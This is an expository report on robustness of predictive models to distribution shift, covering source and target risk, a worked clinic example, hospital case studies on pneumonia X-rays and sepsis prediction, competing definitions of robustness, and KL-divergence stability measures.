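# Robustness to Distribution Shift: Stable Performance and the Choice of Remedy

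## What a distribution shift is

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic model on last year's patients, then use it on this year's or sell it to a hospital in another city. In either case, the patients, the equipment or the doctors' habits may differ from those in the training data. Models often make more errors after such a shift. The usual tests don't detect this problem because developers run them on more data of the kind they already had.

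A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed the term "dataset shift" for the same thing. It found that earlier work had used many names, including "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", which made the literature hard to search. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls data from the changed distribution "out-of-distribution".

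### Risk, source and target

A prediction problem has inputs X and an outcome Y. For a model that reads chest X-rays, X is the image and Y is whether the patient has pneumonia. The model is a function f that maps an input X to a prediction f(X). A loss function ℓ measures how bad that prediction is, given the true outcome. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the simplest loss, which is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one.

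We can learn little from the loss on one patient, so we judge a model by its risk, or expected loss. This is the average loss over all the cases that a distribution would produce, each weighted by its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of an error, so a model with 90% accuracy has a risk of 10%.

Risk belongs to a model and a distribution together, and the same model has as many risks as there are places to use it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, write P for the distribution that produced the training data and Q for the distribution on which the model is used. These are the source distribution and the target distribution, and each has its own risk:

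- source risk = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]
- target risk = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The model and the loss are identical in both lines. Only the distribution behind the average differs.

Nobody can compute either number exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Developers instead minimise the average loss over the training examples, which *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls the empirical risk. This average understates the model's risk because the model has adapted to those examples. So developers also average the loss over held-out examples, which they never train on. This gives a fair estimate of risk under the distribution that produced the held-out examples. That distribution is nearly always P, because the held-out examples nearly always come from a random split of the original data.

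Target risk is harder to estimate because the necessary outcomes are often missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to estimate the target risk of a fixed model when the target data include inputs but no outcomes, and the source data include outcomes for only some people.

### A test at two clinics

In an invented example, a test for a disease detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive in 10% of healthy people. At the source clinic, 10% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 80 of them test positive, while 900 are healthy and 90 of them test positive. So 80 of the 170 positive results are correct, and a patient who tests positive has a 47% chance of having the disease.

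Now suppose a classifier sees only the test result and flags a patient when the chance of disease is above 50%. It flags nobody. It is also right about 900 patients in 1,000, which is 90% accuracy. Flagging everyone with a positive test would be right about 890. Odd as it looks, flagging nobody really is the most accurate rule at this clinic. (Accuracy is a poor yardstick for a medical test, since missing an ill patient usually costs more than a false alarm, and a loss function that reflected this would lead to a different rule. Accuracy keeps the arithmetic short.)

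A clinic where 40% of patients have the disease then adopts the same classifier. The classifier still flags nobody, so it misses 400 patients in 1,000 and its accuracy is 60%. Its risk has risen from 10% to 40%, although neither the test nor the classifier has changed.

Testing on 1,000 held-out patients from the source clinic would have given an estimated accuracy of 90%, give or take about one percentage point. With 100,000 patients the margin would shrink to a tenth of a point, but adding more source patients, however many, would not move the estimate towards 60%.

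### Two ways to write the same distribution

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can be split into two factors in either order:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The first version combines how common each input is with how likely each outcome is given that input, while the second combines how common each outcome is with how likely each input is given that outcome. Both hold for every distribution, by the product rule of probability, but they can describe the same change very differently, as the two clinics show.

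| | Source clinic | New clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome first** | | |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 40% |
| Positive tests among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Positive tests among the healthy | 10% | 10% |
| **Input first** | | |
| Patients who test positive | 17% | 38% |
| Ill among those who test positive | 47% | 84% |
| Ill among those who test negative | 2% | 13% |

Only the share of patients who are ill has changed when the table puts the outcome first, but every figure has changed when it puts the input first. An analyst who looked only at the lower half of the table might wrongly conclude that the test no longer works as it did.

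Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two versions by whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. In credit card fraud, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the inputs come first. In medical diagnosis, the disease usually produces the symptoms, so the outcome comes first. But if a diagnostic model takes in age and smoking as well as symptoms, its inputs include both causes and effects of the disease, and neither order fits cleanly.

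Factoring the distribution by cause is useful because real changes tend to affect specific parts of the process that generates the data. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) treats a shift as a change to some part of that process, such as new X-ray machines or new treatment habits. If the factors match the parts of the process, some of them may stay the same after a shift. This isn't guaranteed, since the new clinic could have both sicker patients and a worse laboratory.

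### Support and overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. Overlap is the condition that inputs common in the target also occur in the source. In the clinic example, overlap clearly holds because the only inputs are "positive" and "negative", and both clinics see plenty of each. With images or long medical records, overlap can easily fail.

Source data provide no information about inputs that occur only in the target. Cai and colleagues point out that the expected loss at a given input is undefined under a distribution that never produces that input, so one can compare how X relates to Y in two distributions only on inputs they share. Dive into Deep Learning describes the same limit for a common fix, which weights the source examples so that the sample resembles the target. An input that never occurs in the source would need infinite weight. Even a non-zero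 probability in the source may not be enough in practice, because a model can learn almost nothing about an input that appears once in a million source cases.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) imposes a stricter condition, called absolute continuity, under which any set of input-outcome pairs that has zero probability in the source must also have zero probability in the target. An example in *Dive into Deep Learning* shows why pairs matter. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the company asked university students to donate instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking. But the source data contained no healthy older men, whom a useful test has to tell apart from the patients. According to the textbook,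 conventional methods were unlikely to rescue the project.

Overlap of inputs is not enough either. The same textbook describes a case where the pictures stay the same but the labels swap, so that every cat is now a dog. The inputs overlap completely, yet a classifier that was 95% accurate is now 5% accurate, and no number of unlabelled pictures collected after the swap would reveal the change. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how source and target are related. Every remedy therefore has to assume that something has stayed the same.

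### Two failures in hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured each network's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

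The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the image therefore scored 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either institution, helped by features such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame. On each hospital's patients alone, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, no better than it did in Indiana. The 0.931 correctly estimated performance on a mixture of the two hospitals, but much of it came from telling the hospitals apart.

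Zech and colleagues tested this with training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut thus raised the held-out score, which developers normally look at, but lowered the score that matters to a new hospital. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases. Networks trained on a single hospital also showed no significant drop there. Still, the experiment's results are hard to explain without the shortcut.

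The second, less clear-cut case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital software, sells the model, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

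It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from different patients, because the two sides were not predicting quite the same Y. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined onset differently. A new definition of the outcome changes the joint distribution, just as new patients do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that another sepsis model's accuracy varied substantially with the definition.

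Performance also depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital tunes on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version at four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Because every site tuned the model, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning. Even after tuning, the sites needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer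 cases at Emory's threshold.

### Two questions

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) start from the X-ray case and several others like it and ask what it means for a model to be robust, a word they could not find in the index of three standard textbooks. The answer isn't obvious. In the clinic example, the classifier was the most accurate one possible at the source, so it is unclear whether its fall to 60% is a defect in the classifier or just a result of the move.

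The other question is how to respond to a shift. Cai and colleagues write, "Different distribution shifts require different solutions," and the cases above make that plausible. Someone who knew the new clinic's disease rate could correct the classifier with simple arithmetic, but no such adjustment would stop the X-ray network from relying on a metal token. This report therefore covers what it means for a model to be robust to a change in its data and how the remedy should depend on what has changed.

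## Robustness defined as stable performance

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between something that should stay stable and something that changes. In the clinic example, the classifier's accuracy should stay stable while the mix of patients changes. In everyday use, people call a coffee machine robust if it works reliably, but they rarely say under what conditions. Freiesleben and Grote consider this sense too vague to test, since hardly anything works under all conditions.

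### The four parts of the definition

Under this definition, anyone who claims that a model is robust has to specify four things:

- the robustness target, which is whatever should stay stable, such as the model's accuracy in use (it has nothing to do with the target distribution)
- the modifier, which is whatever changes, such as the distribution of patients
- the domain, which is the set of changes that the model has to withstand
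- the tolerance, which is how far the robustness target may move

The robustness target T is robust to the modifier M if no change within the domain D moves T by more than the tolerance α:

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d is a distance, such as the difference between two accuracies, and T | do(M = m) is the value of T once someone sets M to m. The "do" notation comes from research on causality, where it distinguishes setting a quantity from observing it. Suppose a classifier's accuracy drops in months with more ill patients, but a less experienced technician also works in those months. The records alone don't show how a higher disease rate by itself would affect accuracy, and the formula concerns only that effect. A model counts as robust if its accuracy would hold under the change, even if nobody carries it out.

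In the clinic example, suppose the modifier is the share of patients who are ill, its domain is 10% to 40%, and the tolerance is five percentage points of accuracy. The classifier that flags nobody drops from 90% to 60% accuracy across this domain, so it isn't robust. It would be robust on a narrower domain of 5% to 15%.

The rule that flags everyone with a positive test is 89% accurate at the source clinic and 86% accurate at the new one, a change within the tolerance, so this rule is robust. The fall to 60% therefore does count against the classifier that flags nobody, even though it was the most accurate one possible at the source. Someone who expected the disease rate to vary could have given up one point of accuracy at the source to gain 26 points at the new clinic.

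Because the definition requires stable performance "for every m", a model is non-robust if its performance falls outside the tolerance on even one distribution in the domain, however unlikely. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability and can therefore look reassuring when a disaster is possible but rare.

The definition also counts improvements as instability if d is an absolute difference. At a clinic where only 2% of patients are ill, the classifier that flags nobody would be 98% accurate, and that eight-point gain would exceed the tolerance. A user who is concerned only about losses needs a one-sided measure.

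### Natural, adversarial and model-induced shifts

Freiesleben and Grote wanted one definition to cover problems that researchers usually study separately. Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. The robustness target is the model's performance in deployment, and the modifier is the distribution of the deployment data. The problems covered by the definition differ in what causes that distribution to change, and therefore in the domain.

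In a natural shift, conditions change without anyone trying to mislead the model. A hospital might buy new cameras, change the lighting or start treating different patients. The domain is then the range of conditions the hospital can expect.

In an adversarial shift, somebody changes the inputs on purpose to cause errors. For example, an attacker could get a model to classify a photograph of a mole as a malignant tumour by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The domain might be every change below a certain size. The formula's strictness suits adversarial shifts well because an attacker looks for the worst case, however rarely it occurs by chance.

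The model can also cause the shift, which researchers call performative prediction. If the hospital used the COVID-19 model to decide whom to treat first, some high-risk patients might avoid that hospital, which would change the population the model is used on. The definition fits this case less well. With a natural shift, a developer can fix a domain in advance and test two models on it. But when models cause the shift, each may produce a different distribution, and there may be no common domain on which to compare them.

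Performance is only one possible robustness target. The definition also covers a model's individual predictions, which perhaps shouldn't change with a loan applicant's gender, and the explanations that other software produces for those predictions. Freiesleben and Grote cite research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers altered the model they were supposed to explain, so their robustness was a fault.

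They use this range of cases to answer the objection that "robustness" is a mere umbrella term for unrelated problems. They argue that if the problems had nothing in common, no single structure would fit them all. This answers the claim that the problems share no structure, but it is weaker evidence that the shared structure is important, since "something stays roughly the same while something else changes" fits a great many things.

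Another objection is that robustness reduces to an existing machine learning concept, most obviously generalisation, which usually means low error on new data from the source distribution. Freiesleben and Grote answer that generalisation in this sense concerns a distribution that doesn't change. A model can generalise perfectly and still fail after a shift, as the classifier that flags nobody does. Extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the training data, is closer to robustness, but it assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. A robust model may have to withstand a change in that relationship too.

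"Out-of-distribution generalisation" is the hardest alternative to "robustness" to dismiss, because it means good performance on data from a different distribution. The main complaint against the term is that people who use it don't say which distributions they mean or how large a drop in performance they would accept. This is a fair complaint about usage, but anyone could add a domain and a tolerance to the definition, and the two concepts would then be nearly the same for questions about performance.

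### Stable but useless

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin for each patient and flags those who get heads. The coin is right for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones, so its accuracy is 50% at every disease rate. This rule satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero, which neither of the other rules can do.

Freiesleben and Grote partly anticipate this. They write that robustness is only worth analysing in a model that already generalises well enough on the source distribution, and they call such generalisation a necessary condition of robustness. But they don't include this condition in their formula or specify how well the model must generalise.

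Other researchers accept the result. In their survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hold that robustness is "orthogonal to performance", so a model that scores very poorly in both training and testing can still be robust. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) postulate that a classifier which gives every input the same label is maximally robust. Their robustness target is the label the classifier assigns, and a constant label can't change. By their definition, the classifier that flags nobody is maximally robust, although its accuracy falls by 30 points at the new clinic.

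Tibo and colleagues have good reason to keep robustness and accuracy separate, because the two can be combined later. They imagine a process that alters each input at random, such as by adding noise to an image. Suppose a classifier has accuracy α before the alteration, and the alteration changes the true label with probability at most ε and the classifier's label with probability δ. Its accuracy afterwards is then at least α − ε − δ. For example, if ε is 2% and δ is 5%, a classifier with 90% accuracy keeps at least 83%. The guarantee is modest, but it is useful when nobody has the true labels for the altered data, because δ can be estimated without them. However, it depends on ε being small. Noise rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but a move to a new clinic can easily replace healthy patients with ill ones.

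Other definitions include the level of performance. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt Freiesleben and Grote's definition so that the tolerance sets a minimum for performance instead of limiting how much it changes. They call a model robust if no change in the domain pushes its performance below that minimum. A rule can meet either condition without meeting the other, as the table shows for four rules. The last rule uses a second invented test, which detects 70% of cases and never gives a false positive.

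| Rule | Source clinic | New clinic | Moves by at most 5 points | At least 80% at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 90% | 60% | No | No |
| Flag positives on the original test | 89% | 86% | Yes | Yes |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Flag positives on the second test | 97% | 88% | No | Yes |

The second test is more accurate than the original at both clinics, yet it exceeds the limit on change and the coin does not. No clinic that cared about accuracy would choose the coin, so a limit on change is a bad way to choose between models unless something else guarantees that they perform well.

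Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *Robust Processing and Learning*, an overview for engineers of wireless systems. They call a system robust if a small change in its circumstances causes only a small change in its cost, and the cost stays below a threshold t throughout the domain. If the cost is the error rate and t is 20%, the coin is not robust. They give a parallel definition in which the circumstances are a probability distribution, so it covers distribution shift directly.

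They also distinguish a "purely robust" decision from one that is also nearly optimal. Pure robustness compares a decision's loss after a change with its own loss before it. The stricter version compares the loss after the change with the lowest loss any decision could have achieved before it. At a source clinic with only the original test, the lowest possible error rate is 10%. At the new clinic, flagging positives on the original test gives an error rate of 14%, four points above this benchmark, while the coin gives 50%, 40 points above it, so the stricter version rules out the coin even without a threshold.

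A further option is to report the two properties separately. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, do this for models that predict the paths of vehicles in traffic. They took about 45,000 driving scenes from a public dataset and divided them in three ways, each time holding back an unusual kind of scene for testing:

- scenes with many road users who don't affect the car (whom they then removed from the scene)
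- scenes where other vehicles posed more danger
- scenes with unusual road layouts

They then gave each model two scores. Both are ratios of errors, and higher is better:

- quality = error of a simple reference model / error of the model
- stability = error of the model without the shift / error of the model with the shift

The reference model receives as input only the car's own past movement, without a map or information about other vehicles. For each score, Navarro and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratio on familiar scenes and the ratio on unusual ones, then average over five measures of error and the three kinds of shift. They explain that loss of performance alone would be misleading because a weak model may have "little to lose".

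The results support the worry. On average over the three shifts, Wayformer had the highest quality, 2.80, but a stability of only 0.95. The reference model had the lowest quality, 1.00 by construction, and the highest stability, 1.03. Across all five models, the ranking by stability was nearly the reverse of the ranking by quality.

A buyer who compares models by stability alone could choose the worse one. A model called AutoBot predicted paths that came too close to another vehicle 2.2% of the time on familiar scenes and 3.2% on the more dangerous ones, a rise of 45%. Wayformer's rate rose by only 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, but on the dangerous scenes it was about twice AutoBot's.

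The exact scores deserve some caution. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division of the data, so small differences between models could be chance. The stability score also depends on how hard the test scenes are. The unusual road layouts were mostly long straight corridors, where a car's past movement predicts its future movement well. The reference model's error in predicting the final position was 7.7 metres on these layouts and 10.7 metres on ordinary test scenes, so much of its high stability may come from easier roads. As Navarro and colleagues acknowledge, the quality score depends on which reference model is used, and there is no obvious standard for choosing one.

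Still, two numbers are better than one. If a hospital knows how a model performs on its own patients, it has little reason to care whether the model did better or worse elsewhere. Stability is useful to a hospital that doesn't know, because a stable model's source score, even the coin's 50%, is a reasonable guide to how the model will perform there.

### What the shared definition adds

Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain and the tolerance to the user. They argue that a universal domain makes little sense because there is always some distribution on which a given model does badly. The right tolerance depends on the stakes, and it should be smaller for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that almost any model is robust for some choice of domain and tolerance, and no useful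 model is robust for every choice. Calling a model robust is therefore almost uninformative without specifying the domain and tolerance.

Even if the definition unifies only the vocabulary, a shared vocabulary can settle some disputes. Tibo and colleagues describe one group of researchers who argued that robustness conflicts with accuracy, and another who found a conflict only when the altered inputs were unlike any real data. Results also differed on whether protection against adversarial inputs helps or hurts under larger shifts. Tibo and colleagues think the researchers disagreed mostly about what robustness means, not about theory or evidence. If each group had stated its domain, it would have been clear that they were studying different things.

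The definition is much less help in fixing a lack of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote explain that a developer tests robustness by keeping the model fixed and varying the distribution, but improves it by holding constant a distribution the model will face and varying the training. For example, the developer might alter the backgrounds of X-rays so that the model learns to ignore them. The definition covers the test but doesn't indicate which change to the training would work. The remedies they list also have little in common, ranging from retraining on new data to defences that tend to work only against certain attacks.

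Their discussion of label shift illustrates the gap. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common but each outcome still produces the same inputs, as at the two clinics. Their example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms, trained on 2020 data and used in 2022, when new variants caused a dry cough and loss of smell less often. This example instead describes a change in the symptoms that the disease produces, whatever happened to the number of cases. The definition still works, because under it both are changes in the distribution. The difference would matter to a hospital, because correcting for a new disease rate wouldn't reveal that the symptoms had changed.

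A user can state in the domain what changes and what stays the same. For example, the domain could be "disease rates from 10% to 40%, with the same test errors" or "the same disease rate, with up to twice as many false positives." The definition accepts either, but someone has to find out which one matches the actual shift. A vague domain such as "other hospitals" doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

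### A limit on all-or-nothing robustness

Some forms of robustness are impossible, however good the model. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves such a result for a model's behaviour on individual inputs. His main example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits. It classifies an image robustly as a 2 if it also classifies every sufficiently similar image as a 2. The behaviour is robust in general only if this holds for every image it labels as a 2.

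The simple case of the proof assumes that "sufficiently similar" means closer than some fixed distance. It also assumes that one can turn any realistic image into any other by small steps, with a realistic image at each step. Suppose the classifier labels one image as a 2 and another as something else:

1. Connect the two images by a chain in which each image is sufficiently similar to the next.
2. The classifier labels the first image as a 2. If this behaviour is robust, it labels the next image as a 2 as well.
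3. The same reasoning applies to each later image, so it labels the last one as a 2.
4. But by assumption it labels the last image as something else, which is a contradiction.

So the only robust behaviours are those that the classifier shows on every image or on none. A classifier that calls everything a 2 would count as robust, but one that can tell a 2 from a 3 would not, because it has to change its answer between two similar images somewhere along the chain.

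The general result doesn't need the chain. Hornischer starts from four principles that seem reasonable for any notion of robust and trustworthy behaviour:

- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: trustworthy behaviour is robust. (He notes that an expert group set up by the European Commission also requires trustworthy AI to be robust.)
- Countermodels: if a model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly doesn't show it. A clearly written 7, for instance, should be robustly not a 2.
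- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the fact that nobody can trick the model into it by a small change to the input.

Together these imply that trustworthy behaviour has no boundary. If a model shows such a behaviour on at least one input similar to a given one, it shows it on all of them. Suppose there is a boundary, so the classifier doesn't call one image a 2 but does call a similar image a 2. Then someone can trick the classifier on the first image. By Moore-closure, "nobody can trick it" is itself a trustworthy behaviour, and it fails here, so by Countermodels there must be an image on which it fails robustly. On that image the classifier robustly doesn't say 2, so it doesn't say 2 on any similar image. But someone can trick it there, so it does say 2 on some similar image, which is a contradiction. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument from the philosophy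 of knowledge which shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth already is.

Hornischer compares three readings of "robust", and what to give up depends on the reading. On the uniform reading, one fixed margin applies to every input. All four principles then hold, so no boundary can separate inputs that are closer together than the margin. This constraint is harmless if the classes are far apart, but no useful classifier can satisfy it if they meet.

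On the non-uniform reading, every input needs some margin, however small. Useful behaviour can then be robust, and Countermodels is the principle that fails. But this requirement is far too weak. If a typical neural network reports a stop sign when its computed probability exceeds 90%, its reports would count as robust however badly its developers had trained it, because a small enough change to the image always leaves the probability above 90%.

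The probabilistic reading requires the model to show the behaviour on most nearby inputs, say 70%, with nearer inputs counting more. It can also avoid the trivial result by giving up Countermodels, and it doesn't make every classifier robust. Hornischer finds it the most promising of the three readings but thinks it needs more work.

Under distribution shift, this also limits the robustness of average performance if one treats performance as pass or fail. Hornischer allows the inputs in his framework to include the distribution on which a model is used, so the chain can run through clinics instead of images. Call two clinics similar if their disease rates differ by less than one percentage point, and let the behaviour be "at least 85% accurate". Flagging patients who test positive on the original test is 85% accurate when half the patients are ill, and slightly less accurate when 50.5% are.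 The behaviour therefore isn't robust on the uniform reading, although accuracy differs by only 0.05 percentage points between the two clinics. Any regulator who sets a minimum accuracy will find clinics just above and just below it.

The result doesn't rule out robustness as Freiesleben and Grote define it for performance, because they compare each distribution in the domain with a single starting point and allow some change. The rule that follows the original test stays within five points of its accuracy at the source for every disease rate from 10% to 40%, and linking clinics through a chain of similar ones doesn't change that. The argument also doesn't defeat the condition of Wang and colleagues that small changes have small effects from any starting point, since small reductions in accuracy at each step may add up to a large one over many steps. For each percentage point increase in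 the disease rate, accuracy falls by a tenth of a point under the rule that follows the original test and by a whole point under the rule that flags nobody.

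## Measuring how stable a model is

A hospital usually can't list every clinic where it might use a model, so it can't compute the model's accuracy at each one. Researchers therefore measure stability against a range of target distributions. They can limit how far the data shift and find the worst performance within that limit, or they can decide what performance is unacceptable and find the smallest shift that produces it.

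In the clinic example, the worst error rate for disease rates from 10% to 40% is 14% if the clinic flags positives on the original test and 40% if it flags nobody. If the clinic instead sets a maximum acceptable error rate of 15%, the rule based on the original test is acceptable for disease rates up to 50%, while flagging nobody is acceptable only up to 15%.

### Worst-case risk

An ambiguity set is the set of target distributions against which a model needs protection. The worst-case risk is the highest risk the model has on any of them:

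worst-case risk = sup { E_Q[R] : Q in the ambiguity set }

R is the model's loss on a single case, and "sup" means the highest value, or the limit that the values approach. (Some methods train a model to minimise this number, but it is also useful for testing a finished model.)

The ambiguity set can be a range of disease rates, but many features of the data may change together. Researchers therefore often include every distribution within some distance ρ of the source. A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

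KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)]

The logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as outcomes that are rare under P become more common under Q. For the move from the source clinic to the new one, the divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. The sum includes only the disease rates because the test behaves the same way at both clinics.

Choosing ρ is difficult because few hospitals could say whether next year's patients will differ from this year's by a divergence of 0.1 or 1. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) avoids this choice by starting from the worst performance the user can tolerate.

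### The smallest harmful shift

Their stability measure is the smallest divergence that raises the expected loss to a threshold y (which has nothing to do with the outcome Y):

I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

A higher value means a more stable model. Users can set the threshold in errors or in money, which they understand better than divergences. Namkoong and colleagues compare this to the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers found it credible that smoking was the cause because a hidden factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the data.

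Searching every possible distribution for the smallest harmful shift sounds hopeless, but a classical result reduces the problem to a search for one number, λ:

I_y(P) = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[e^(λR)] }

This is the dual form of the definition. It also identifies the worst distribution, which weights each source case in proportion to e^(λR), so cases with high losses count more. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. The right λ is just large enough for the weighted average loss to reach y.

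For example, suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of a loss above t is e^(−t). Small losses are common and large ones are rare. The calculation has four steps:

1. For this distribution, E_P[e^(λR)] = 1/(1 − λ) whenever λ is below 1.
2. The quantity to maximise is therefore λy + log(1 − λ).
3. Its derivative is zero at λ = 1 − 1/y.
4. Substituting this value gives I_y = y − 1 − log y.

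A threshold of 2 gives 2 − 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, roughly the size of the shift between the two clinics. A threshold of 4 gives about 1.61, so doubling the average loss a second time takes a much larger shift than doubling it once.

When the threshold is 2, λ is ½ and each case has weight ½e^(R/2). A case with no loss counts half as much as before, and one with a loss of 4 counts 3.7 times as much. The reweighted losses still follow an exponential distribution, but with mean 2.

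We can also do the calculation in reverse. If the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a divergence of 0.31, the worst-case risk is 2. If the limit is 1.61, the worst-case risk is 4. The two measures are therefore inverses here, and we can read both from a graph of y − 1 − log y. They differ only in whether the user chooses the risk or the divergence.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the same idea to statistical conclusions, such as the claim that a job programme raises earnings. Their s-value is the highest value of e^(−KL(Q‖P)) among distributions Q under which the estimated quantity is zero. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a small shift could overturn the conclusion. If the quantity is the average of R − y, the s-value is e^(−I_y), so the exponential example gives 0.74 for a threshold of 2 and 0.20 for a threshold of 4.

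The s-value measures a different kind of uncertainty from a p-value or a confidence interval, both of which describe the error from seeing only a sample. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is e^(−μ²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on the sample size. A study of a million people can leave almost no doubt that a treatment helps on average where the study took place, even if a small change in the population would reverse the result. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) uses the KL divergence in a similar way for experiments, measuring the distance to the nearest mix of participants for which a claim about the average treatment effect would fail.

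### Rare losses and unseen inputs

Nobody knows P exactly, so Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation in the dual form with an average over the observed losses. This average is easy to compute but becomes unreliable as the threshold rises.

In the exponential example, at a threshold of 4, half of the weight in the worst distribution falls on losses above 2.8, and only one source case in 16 has a loss that high. At a threshold of 10, half of the weight falls on about one source case in 1,000, so the estimate depends on a handful of cases even when the sample looks large.

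Quadrupling the data halves the typical error of an ordinary average. Namkoong and colleagues prove that their estimate improves at this rate for moderate thresholds but more slowly for high ones. For losses with tails like those in the example, halving the error at a threshold of 4 can take roughly 16 times as much data or more. At a threshold of 8, it can take 256 times as much. They also prove that no other estimator can do substantially better in the worst case.

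A small sample can even make a model look perfectly stable. In 100 cases from the example, the largest loss is usually below 6. When it is, no reweighting of those cases can produce an average loss of 6, so the estimated stability at that threshold is infinite, although the true value is about 3.2. A developer who sees an infinite score should therefore check the largest loss in the sample before concluding that the model is stable.

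The measure has a second problem, which more source data won't solve. The KL divergence is infinite if the target distribution contains anything that the source never produces, so the measure ignores every such shift. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because they apply the measure to losses, which often have a long, continuous range. They have a point, since a patient unlike any in the source may still produce a loss similar in size to those in the source data. But the source data can't show how large that loss would be or how many such patients will arrive.

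### Restricting what can change

When losses vary in size, the measure can distinguish systems with similar average losses. Namkoong and colleagues compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network had the lowest average cost, 1,869, against 1,904 for a simple rule based on waiting costs and service speed. But with the threshold set at about twice the network's average cost, the simple rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 against 0.225. It also did better under five simulated changes in job arrival rate or server speed.

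If the loss is either 0 or 1, however, the measure gives no information beyond the error rate. The most harmful shift gives more weight to the cases the model gets wrong, and the size of that shift depends only on the share of such cases in the source data. Two models with the same source error rate therefore have the same measured stability, even if one makes all its errors on a group of patients that is about to grow.

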